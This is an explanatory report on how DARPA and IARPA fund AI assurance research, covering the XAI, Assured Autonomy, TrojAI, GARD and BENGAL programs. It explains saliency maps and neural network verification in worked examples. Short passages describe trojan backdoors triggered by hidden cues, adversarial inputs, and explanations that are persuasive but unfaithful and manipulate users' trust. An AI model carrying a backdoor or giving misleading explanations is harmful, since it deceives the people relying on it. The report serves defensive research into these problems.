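# DARPA and IARPA as funders of AI assurance and robustness research

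## What are DARPA and IARPA, and how do their research programs work?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are United States government agencies that fund risky technical research. DARPA serves the armed forces, and IARPA serves the intelligence agencies. Both choose the problems, contract with universities, companies and laboratories to do the research, and check the results. Since about 2017, both have funded research on whether people can rely on artificial intelligence. Researchers study how to make an AI system's decisions understandable to its users, prove that it will stay within safe limits, and keep attackers from fooling it or hiding something inside it.

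### The two agencies

President Eisenhower founded DARPA (originally ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised the United States by launching the Sputnik satellite. It belongs to the Defense Department but is separate from the Army, Navy and other services. The department now calls itself the Department of War. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) uses the new name, but most documents on the AI programs predate the change. DARPA says its mission is to create technological surprise for US national security, and it works through six technical offices. It is small for an agency with a budget of about $4 billion. According to a description on HeroX, a website for prize competitions, it has about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers who together oversee about 250 programs.

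IARPA dates from 2007. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the intelligence agencies wanted the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military. IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and now comes under ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology (IARPA, 2026). IARPA has two research offices. Analysis works on getting more out of the data that analysts have, and Collection works on sensors and other ways of gathering data. IARPA (2017) listed 16 customers, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Treasury. A problem that interests only one of them is usually a poor candidate for an IARPA program, since the larger agencies have their own research organizations.

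### From an idea to a call for proposals

Every program starts with a program manager, an official on a limited term who designs the program, chooses its research teams and can stop their funding. DARPA (2016) put the usual term at four or five years and said that staff ID badges show its end date. IARPA hires on contracts of three to five years, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, and recruits from universities, companies, national laboratories and other agencies. Office directors may have topics they would like covered, but a topic gets no program unless a program manager wants to champion it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, written for Congress, supports DARPA's somewhat promotional account of itself on this point. Because terms are limited, the manager who launches a program has often left before it ends, and a new one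 takes over.

The program manager has to defend the idea against eight questions. George Heilmeier, an engineer whose early work helped to make liquid crystal displays possible, wrote them while running DARPA from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* still presents them as the test for every proposed program. In condensed form they are:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
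3. What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

IARPA combines these into five questions, and the version in its *Frequently Asked Questions* has no separate question about risk. In both versions, the "exams" matter most for what comes later, because they become the numerical targets that research teams have to meet.

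DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) is an example. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides from the program manager's August 2016 briefing for possible applicants, contains most of the eight answers. The goal was to let users of a machine-learning system understand why it had made a recommendation and when to trust it. Current practice fell short because the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were also the hardest to understand. Gunning named three new approaches, which were training neural networks to learn features that people can interpret, learning models with a more readable structure, and deriving a simple model from the behavior of an opaque one. The work would matter to analysts sifting through video and operators sending out drones. Each team would cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, and the research would run from 2017 to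 2021. To test the systems, people would use them to do a task, and an evaluator would measure whether the explanations helped.

Many ideas need more groundwork than that. A program manager who lacks facts about a field can publish a request for information. Rob Rahmer, a former director of IARPA's Office of Analysis, said on the podcast IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt* that such a request usually means a program in that area will follow within six months to a year. He also complained mildly that researchers often reply with a proposal when the agency wants answers to its questions. If it is unclear whether an idea can work at all, the agency can fund a seedling, a small, short project that tests whether the idea deserves a full program. A seedling typically lasts 9 to 12 months and costs less than $1 million, according to IARPA's *Engage With Us*. In 2017 researchers could send IARPA a seedling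 proposal at any time, but by the time of Rahmer's interview the agency had no open call for them.

BENGAL, IARPA's effort on the weaknesses of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), falls between a seedling and a program. IARPA's call, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), labels it a "targeted super seedling". IARPA offered teams one year of work with an option for a second, and said larger programs might follow.

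For a full program, the manager next pitches the idea to the agency's leaders, who decide whether to fund it. At DARPA, that means committing millions or tens of millions of dollars. If they approve, the agency usually holds a proposers' day, where the manager presents the program's goals, structure, measures and timetable to potential applicants and takes questions. IARPA tells attendees nearly everything except the program's total budget. IARPA's *Proposers' Days* notes that the questions can help the manager refine the call before its release, so potential applicants have some influence on the rules. In the afternoon, the government staff typically leave and the researchers look for partners. The events have grown: Rahmer remembered about 75 possible researchers at the older ones and almost 500 at the largest, and one in January 2026 drew more than 550 registrants, according to IARPA (2026).

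The agency then publishes a broad agency announcement, which sets out the program's goals and invites proposals. At IARPA, applicants usually have 45 to 60 days to respond. The announcement defines the problem but lets applicants choose the method. Gunning went further and asked XAI applicants to suggest their own test problems for the first phase. BENGAL applicants began with a three-page white paper that answered a version of Heilmeier's questions, and IARPA refused to consider any paper that lacked a feasible, repeatable way to measure progress.

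### Choosing, testing and stopping

Government experts review the proposals, with advice from outside specialists. IARPA keeps its reviewers' names secret. One of its seedling calls, from IARPA, has them judge scientific merit, contribution to the agency's mission, the work plan and the team's experience. Even a strong field guarantees nothing: another IARPA call reserves the right to fund all of the proposals or none. Nor do the reviewers have the last word. DARPA likes to recount how its experts advised against a "crazy" design for vehicle armor, whose inventor promised to improve survival in bomb attacks fivefold when they thought a doubling was about the limit. The agency funded it anyway and got a tenfold improvement. (Cases where the experts were right presumably make worse anecdotes.)

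The agencies call the winning teams performers. A program normally has several performers taking different approaches to the same problem. For XAI, Gunning expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems and one team of psychologists to work out what makes an explanation good.

The research proceeds in phases, with milestones that the program manager sets at the start. In the first phase of XAI, each team would show its system on the problem it had proposed, while a separate evaluator designed a common set of problems. In the second phase, every team would work on the common problems and finish by delivering software that others could use. BENGAL has tighter deadlines, with software and results due to IARPA in months 4, 7 and 10 of the first year. A team's chance of a second year depends partly on whether someone else can install its software without much help.

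An independent test and evaluation team, paid by the program, measures what performers deliver. In XAI, this team also had to test existing machine-learning methods to provide a baseline for judging the new ones. In BENGAL, performers design and run their own tests, and the independent team verifies or repeats them. This is a weaker check than a common test, since each team chooses what to test, but it is hard to see what single test would suit topics as different as political bias and leaked secrets. IARPA protects the evaluators' independence partly through its rules on who may apply. Federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers, which have privileged access to government information, cannot compete for its program funding. The BENGAL call lists these kinds of organization as possible evaluators.

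Poor results can end a contract or a whole program. Pamela Melroy, a DARPA deputy office director, said in 2016 that the agency usually ends a contract by cutting it back to the work already done plus a final report. DARPA dropped a low-cost satellite launcher this way at the end of 2015, after tests showed that its fuel was dangerously volatile and while commercial launch companies were already bringing prices down. IARPA typically pays performers a year at a time, and later periods depend on performance, the agency's priorities and available funding. Programs can also end for reasons other than the research. Rahmer once managed a program that needed data from other organizations, and it ended after all three of his plans for getting the data failed. Good performers go on to the next phase, and money saved on a weak team can pay for more testing or for another program.

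The last step is transition, which means handing results to a military service, agency, company or open-source community that will use them. IARPA does not deploy technology itself. To avoid building something nobody uses, it brings in future users, whom it calls transition partners, while the program manager is still designing the program. They explain what they need and may supply their current tool as a baseline to beat. According to Rahmer, many technologies find a user even though they miss the program's final targets, because they are still better than what an agency has.

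IARPA has recently begun to shorten this process. In April 2026, it opened five AI programs in a new format, the Emerging Technology Accelerator, which is meant to speed up delivery to the intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). Smith (2026) explains in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* that the agency will use prototype agreements, which are flexible contracts that let it make awards sooner and attract companies that rarely work for the government. The programs apply AI to circuit design, satellite imagery, coded language, locating videos by their sound and assessing neurological conditions from video, but none is about the trustworthiness of AI itself.

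### Prize challenges

Both agencies can also hold prize challenges instead of requesting proposals. The agency publishes a problem and a scoring method, competitors submit solutions, and the best ones win money. DARPA offers prizes of up to $10 million. In its 2017 overview, IARPA promised winners cash and "bragging rights".

A contract pays a team to attempt the work on the basis of a written plan, while a prize pays for a result. With a prize, the agency doesn't have to predict who will succeed, and a small group with no record of government work can enter. However, competitors carry more of the risk, the agency has less control over their work, and the problem must be one that can be scored clearly. Finding flaws in software suits this format well because organizers can plant known flaws and count how many each competitor finds. DARPA used a contest for this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge.

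### Grants and company laboratories

Most academic research is funded by peer-reviewed grants, such as those of the National Science Foundation. The researcher picks the question, other scientists score the proposal, and the grant normally runs to its end whatever the early results. At DARPA and IARPA, the program manager picks the question, several teams work on it at the same time, and someone outside the teams evaluates their results. Attitudes to failure also differ. Dimitrios Donavos, who hosts IARPA's podcast, observed that applicants for academic grants often have to provide data showing that the work is feasible, which in practice means having already done some of it. IARPA has little interest in such proposals, and Rahmer advised anyone who already knows how to build the proposed technology to find an investor.

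The drawback for a university is that a doctoral student may need five years of funding, which IARPA cannot promise. In IARPA's frequently asked questions, one institution asked whether the agency could provide money up front for all the years a doctoral student would need, as the institution required. IARPA replied that it typically pays yearly and that optional periods depend on performance.

The two systems overlap. DARPA and IARPA also rely on expert reviewers, and UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism* tells the university's grant writers that most other funders have built Heilmeier's questions into their own criteria.

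Researchers inside an AI company can work on its newest models, with access to internals and training data that outsiders rarely get, and a fix that works can go straight into the product. But the company decides what to study, how to test it and how much to publish. A government program has less access to the models but more independence from the company. BENGAL required tools that work across different language models and their successive versions, which is sensible because agencies will buy models from several suppliers and cannot take each supplier's word that they are safe. It also asked applicants to state any limits on their access to the models. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* states that the agency's awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, although it does restrict other work, for instance where results would reveal how well a military system performs.

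### What "trustworthy" means here

A model that picks out vehicles in drone video is robust if it keeps working correctly on unusual or deliberately manipulated inputs, such as footage shot in fog or footage of a truck with a pattern painted on its roof to make the model classify it as a bus. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Explainability is the degree to which a user can find out why the model flagged one truck and ignored another, and so judge when it is likely to be wrong.

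Security means protecting the model from anyone who wants to corrupt it, steal it or extract secrets from it. An attack can happen long before the drone takes off. Whoever trained the model might have planted a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain sticker on a windshield. A model with a trojan could still pass every ordinary accuracy test.

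Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. Robustness, explainability and security all contribute to assurance, but none of them is enough to establish it. A model may withstand every attack its testers thought of and still fail against a new one, and a bad decision may come with a clear explanation. The evidence can come from testing or, for some systems, from formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the system meets a specified property for every input in a specified range. A proof covers more cases than testing can, but it applies only to that property and range.

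All of this work concerns possible flaws in AI itself. The AI Cyber Challenge instead used AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. Success there makes the repaired software safer and shows that the AI is capable, but it does not show whether the AI itself is robust, secure or explainable. BENGAL includes both kinds of work, since most of its topics concern faults in language models but one includes using such models to judge how reliable a news source is.

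| Program | Agency | Opened | Question under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2016 | Can AI systems explain their decisions well enough for users to know when to trust them? |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Can engineers guarantee the safety of vehicles and other machines that contain learning components? |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | 2019 | How can a model withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it? |
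| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | IARPA | 2019 | Can an inspector tell whether a trained model contains a hidden backdoor? |
| In the Moment | DARPA | 2022 | Can software make hard choices, as in battlefield triage, in line with the judgment of people whom others trust? |
| BENGAL | IARPA | 2023 | How can intelligence analysts detect and limit bias, invented facts, leaks and bad sources in language models? |
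| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023 | Can AI find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used software without human help? |

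## What did the Explainable AI program learn about explanations?

The Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from May 2017 to 2021. Its research teams found that explanations can help people predict what an AI system will do and work better alongside it. But the benefit depended on the task, the user and how much guidance the user got, and no type of explanation worked best in every case.

### The problem and the program's three parts

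In the program's 2016 announcement, Gunning described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could print out its reasoning steps as an explanation. Those systems were also expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked much better, but a model trained this way forms its own internal representations, which people cannot simply read. Besides the reasons for a decision, Gunning wanted users to know when a system would succeed or fail and how to correct its errors. (He thought that correcting errors was probably beyond most methods of the time.)

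The intended user was an expert in the task but not in machine learning, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). Explanations would help video analysts filter out false alarms and help operators decide which missions to give a drone trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

The research had three parts: models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation work. Gunning expected breakthroughs to come from combining models with interfaces, so each development team had to build both. Gunning and Aha reported 11 of these teams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent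 evaluator.

DARPA asked the psychologists for a computational model of explanation, meaning software that could predict how well an explanation would work. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the team was developing a "theoretical" model instead. The psychologists did review the research on explanation and help write the evaluation framework that the other teams used as a template.

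### Kinds of explanation

Several teams used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. They are quick to read and can work with an existing model. However, a map shows only where the important evidence is, so the user has to guess how the model used it.

Other teams built models out of parts that people could inspect. The University of California, Berkeley used neural module networks, which divide a question about an image into smaller questions. UCLA combined neural networks with graphs that break a scene or task into its components, and the University of Texas at Dallas used models based on probability and logic. These designs show people more than a highlighted region does, but they limit developers to certain kinds of model.

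Rutgers University developed software that explained a model's decision by choosing the few training examples that would best teach a person why the model had reached it. In a demonstration that Gunning presented in 2017, the software showed similar and contrasting faces to explain why the model had classified a face as angry. Rutgers later worked with GE Healthcare on medical images that might show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Turek, the program manager at the time, reported in a 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that radiologists who used the system could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is encouraging because a doctor who can anticipate an algorithm's mistakes is better able to overrule it.

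Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, tried to identify what caused an AI's choices. Its team changed one feature of a situation at a time, watched how the AI's choice changed, and built a separate causal model from the results. It took this approach because users think in terms of recognizable features rather than pixels. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected someone in brighter clothes. But Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) explained in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many different changes could usually have altered a decision, and nobody had a reliable way to choose which ones to show. People make such choices using common sense, which software lacks. If a gardener and the Queen of England both fail to water some flowers, people blame the gardener, although water from either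 would have saved the flowers.

### A saliency map, step by step

Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) is a saliency method that needs no access to a model's internals. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random parts of an image, recorded the model's score for a class, and repeated this thousands of times. The importance of a pixel is the average score across the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. For a pixel λ in an image I:

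S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to hide, I ⊙ M is the image after masking, f is the model's score for the class, and E is the average over masks.

Suppose a drone photo has just three regions: a truck, a road and the sky. The model's score for "truck" depends on the first two as follows, and hiding the sky makes no difference. (The numbers are made up.)

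| Truck visible? | Road visible? | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

Each row occurs once with the sky visible and once without it, which makes eight equally likely masks. The truck's importance is the average score of the four masks that keep it, which is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. The same calculation gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.60 for the road and (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.475 for the sky.

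The sky is irrelevant but still scores 0.475, because that is the average over all eight masks. A region's importance is how far its score rises above that average. The truck is the most important region, as it should be, but the road also contributes, so a user might reasonably worry about how the model would handle a truck parked on grass.

Petsiuk and colleagues could not try every mask because a photo has too many pixels, so they estimated the average from a sample of 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the model. They also hid soft-edged patches instead of single pixels, because scattered missing pixels can themselves distort a classifier's output. In one photo of sheep, a standard image model also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the model's training data contained few black sheep.

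### What happened when people used the explanations

XAI's evaluators measured whether users liked an explanation, as well as their mental models, task performance and appropriate trust. A user's mental model is what they know about how the system works, which evaluators measured by, for instance, asking the user to predict its next decision. Task performance was how well the user and the system did the job together, and appropriate trust meant relying on the system when it was right and not when it was wrong. Gunning and Aha's plan compared people who used an explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, plus a control group who used a standard system that could not explain itself.

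By 2021, the studies had involved about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment without supervision, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Turek drew these lessons:

- Users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that doesn't.
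- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Users' trust rises significantly more if they can also give the system advice.

Turek's slides give no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much these findings matter in practice. The teams' reports are more informative.

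Oregon State University's team began with a simple game in which an AI tank chose which of four areas to attack. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions, then described how they thought the AI worked. Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Predictions were erratic in every group, and the researchers saw no sign that any group improved with practice.

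The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of how the AI worked because it had no coherent model of the game it was playing. So the team built an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy video game, that planned by looking ahead through possible moves, and showed users the tree of moves it had considered. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw this tree made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the AI's reasoning, while the 11 who saw only the current options made 20 such comments.

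Oregon State's clearest success came from changing what users did with the explanations. The team adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. Users predicted the AI's move, watched it, and then explained it. People who used this routine reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no routine. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI is a form of teaching, and that giving someone an explanation is not enough.

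Charles River first learned that some systems have no general strategy to explain. Its team trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game, about as well as a person. The agent seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the team's software could not sensibly explain its moves. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem lay in the agent. When they removed enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed each time. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule. For assurance, the failed explanation was arguably as valuable as a good one, because it led the team to a weakness that ordinary play had hidden.

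The same team later had people defend a base in StarCraft II and let them hand half of their troops to an AI. The researchers had rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the rounds, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map combined with an odd number of friendly soldiers. After seeing explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher with it. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. Some participants worked around the flaw by luring enemies out of the bottom left. This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the conditions were favorable because the planted flaws followed neat rules that an explanation could reveal, unlike the Amidar agent's natural flaws.

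The participants' wrong ideas about the AI were surprisingly hard to correct. Some dismissed the AI after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as "scared" or "overwhelmed." To correct these ideas, the researchers had to walk participants through the interface and have them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. An analyst with many recommendations to check is unlikely to have time for that.

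Explanation methods also had technical uses. Berkeley's Guided Zoom checks whether a classifier based its decision on the same kind of evidence it relied on in training, and revises the decision if necessary. According to Turek's figures, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft. Carnegie Mellon's team used explanation tools to help people find backdoors, in a collaboration with IARPA's TrojAI program.

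### Persuasive but false explanations

A common criticism of explainable AI is that an explanation can convince people without being faithful, meaning that it does not describe what caused the model's decision. DARPA did not rule out such explanations. Gunning's announcement suggested that software might "rationalize" plausible explanations by observing a model from outside. DARPA also told applicants that an explanation only had to give an understandable reason for the decision, and need not persuade the user that it was correct. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) cites a 2020 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations manipulated experts' trust in a model. Even when explanations are faithful, more detail can increase trust but also lead people to rely on a system too much, according to evidence cited in *Don't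 Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020).

XAI tested users' predictions of the system's behavior as well as their opinions. This helps detect false explanations, because people who believe one should predict the system badly. But a false explanation might still lead to accurate predictions in ordinary cases and fail only in the rare ones that matter most.

Petsiuk and colleagues responded more directly by taking people out of the test. They argued that human judges reward a map for matching human expectations. If a model recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map should highlight the road, but a judge who expects to see only the car will mark the map down. Their deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, as ranked by the map, and measures how fast the model's score falls. In the truck example, removing the truck, then the road, then the sky takes the score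 from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the score is plotted against the share of the image removed, the area under the curve is 0.30, and lower is better. A map that ranked the sky above the road would look equally sensible to most people, but its area would be 0.37.

On a widely used image model, RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, two leading alternatives. It also did best on the reverse test, which adds the important pixels first. Researchers can therefore measure faithfulness without asking people, but these tests have their own problems. Images with missing pieces are unlike those the model normally processes, and it may, for example, classify an oval patch on a blank background as a balloon. The comparison also probably favors RISE, because RISE finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image and the deletion test scores it in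 much the same way.

### Satisfied but mistaken users

Critics also object that being satisfied with a system does not show that a user understands it. This applies to Turek's first lesson, because people may prefer a system that explains itself and still misunderstand it. The program's psychologists agreed, so they measured satisfaction and understanding separately. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues also warned that even good performance does not prove understanding. They cited an older experiment in which people ran a simulated factory process well with a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked. They therefore recommended testing users' mental models in more than one way, such as asking users both to predict what the system will do and to draw a diagram of it.

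Some of Charles River's participants were dissatisfied with correct explanations, which supports keeping the measures separate. That still leaves open which measure should count. A drone operator may only need to know when the drone will fail, but someone who has to approve it for untested missions needs to know why it would fail.

### The link to today's interpretability research

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, often for the benefit of researchers rather than end users. XAI supported some of this research. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, April 2017) introduced a way to label the individual units of an image model by matching each unit's activity to one of a large collection of labeled visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colors. The paper appeared just before XAI began, so the program did not fund the original idea. But an extended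 version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) both credit an XAI contract in their acknowledgements.

The same contract number appears in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, which studied where a language model stores facts and how to change them. This is the program's strongest documented link to current work on language models. The money probably came through the team of Raytheon BBN, a defense research company. The team's official task was to explain answers to questions about images. Antonio Torralba of MIT, an author of the earlier papers, belonged to that team, and the 2022 paper's acknowledgements include both him and the team's leader. The paper also credits another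 DARPA program and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and the acknowledgements don't show what would have happened without DARPA's share.

By 2026, XAI's results are mostly of historical interest. Its teams studied image classifiers and game-playing agents, while today's leading systems are language models that can write explanations on request, though the explanations are no easier to check. Researchers now also study more than single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers combinations of neurons and the features that sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

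Recent papers still use some of the older work as a reference point. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), a study of a different type of neural network, cites both the 2020 work on individual units and the 2022 work on facts in GPT. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control. If a method that uses a model's internals is no more faithful than RISE, using the internals has added nothing. Progress in research on users is less clear. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, still notes a shortage of studies that test whether explanations work.

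## Could Assured Autonomy prove that learning systems are safe?

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which ran from 2018 to 2022, could only partly prove that learning systems are safe. An explanation helps someone judge a decision a model has already made, but whoever approves a self-driving vehicle has to know how it will behave in situations it has not met yet. The program tried to gain that knowledge through mathematical proof. Its researchers proved useful properties of individual neural networks and built software to detect when a vehicle had left the conditions a proof covered. The demonstrations DARPA reported did not include a proof that a whole vehicle was safe.

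### Proofs, monitors and assurance cases

The obvious way to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe is to drive it until its accident rate can be compared with that of human drivers. In the briefing *Assured Autonomy* (2017), program manager Sandeep Neema cited a RAND Corporation report to show that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of real trips, but DARPA (2017) warned that it gives little confidence about rare disasters. Existing safety standards didn't help much either, because they were written for systems that a person controls and that stop learning once they enter service.

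Neema's goal was "continual assurance." Engineers would establish confidence in a vehicle while designing it, and software would keep checking whether that confidence was still justified while the vehicle operated. For example, an unmanned aircraft might use a neural network to steer along a taxiway from camera images. Before the aircraft moves, engineers could use formal verification to prove that the steering command never exceeds a safe limit as long as the inputs stay within a stated range. While it moves, a run-time monitor checks that the inputs are in that range and triggers a simpler, safer behavior if they are not.

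An assurance case connects the two in a structured argument. It starts from a claim, such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway," and supports it with smaller claims, each of which rests on a proof, a test or a monitor's readings. Neema called much of this support conditional evidence, because it counts only while certain conditions hold. The program therefore aimed for assurance cases that software could re-evaluate during operation. For example, if mud covers the camera, the claim about the inputs fails, and so does the argument that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway.

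Building a good monitor is a research problem because nobody can list every strange input in advance. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors based on a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. In the standard form of this method, engineers set aside some normal examples and score how unusual each one is. The monitor then scores each new input the same way and calculates what share of the normal examples were at least as unusual. If only 1% were, the network is probably outside the conditions it was trained for, and its output deserves little trust.

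When the program began, tools could analyze systems with a little over 10 dimensions (quantities such as position and speed) and no learned components. Neema wanted them to handle 100 dimensions and four to six complex learned components by the end. He also wanted monitors to use no more than 10% of the system's computing resources, and the number of physical trials to fall to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000. These targets were examples, and applicants had to propose their own.

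### How to prove something about a neural network

Most of the networks in this research are built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a unit is either on or off. Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each take any value from 0 to 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose that y is a steering command and that any value above 1.5 is dangerous. A tester could try a million pairs of inputs without finding one that produces a dangerous command, but infinitely many pairs would remain untested. A verifier has to prove that no pair of inputs can produce a value above 1.5.

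The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1. The unit h1 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, while h2 reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the two units can't both reach 1 at once. The interval method overestimates y because it treats them as independent. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such failures "stupid mistakes," though it adds that methods of this general kind work well in practice.

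A better method, CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give its formula for a straight line that is never below the ReLU. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x2 cancels, leaving y ≤ x1 + 0.5. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 1.5, which is what the engineers needed to prove.

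If the safe limit were 1.2, these lines would fail too, although the property would still be true. The verifier would then have to split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. Each unit can be on or off, which makes four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Off | On | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |

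Since y is at most 1 in every case, it is at most 1 overall. This method uses no approximation, so with enough time it always gives a definite answer. The interval and CROWN methods sometimes return "unknown," but if implemented correctly, they never certify a false property.

*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) explains two main ways to reach the same kind of answer. Reachability methods pass the whole set of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the resulting set of outputs touches the danger zone. In the example, the set of inputs is a square, and the two units cut it along its diagonals into four triangles, one for each row of the table. Approximate versions avoid some of the cutting by enclosing the pieces in a simpler shape.

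Solver-based methods instead turn the network and the forbidden outcome into a set of equations and inequalities, with an on-off variable for each unit. A general-purpose solver then tries to find inputs that satisfy all of them, which would give engineers a concrete example of the failure, or to prove that none exist. Imperial College London's *Assured Autonomy* describes VENUS, a tool of this type that the Imperial team built for the program. VENUS looks for dependencies between units, such as one that must be off whenever another is on, and skips the combinations that cannot occur.

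Shortcuts like these matter because every additional unit can double the number of cases. Two units make four cases, and 300 make about 2 × 10^90, far more than any computer could check. The problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network. Good tools use quickly computed bounds to eliminate huge groups of cases at once, and they split only the units whose state is in doubt. Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations.

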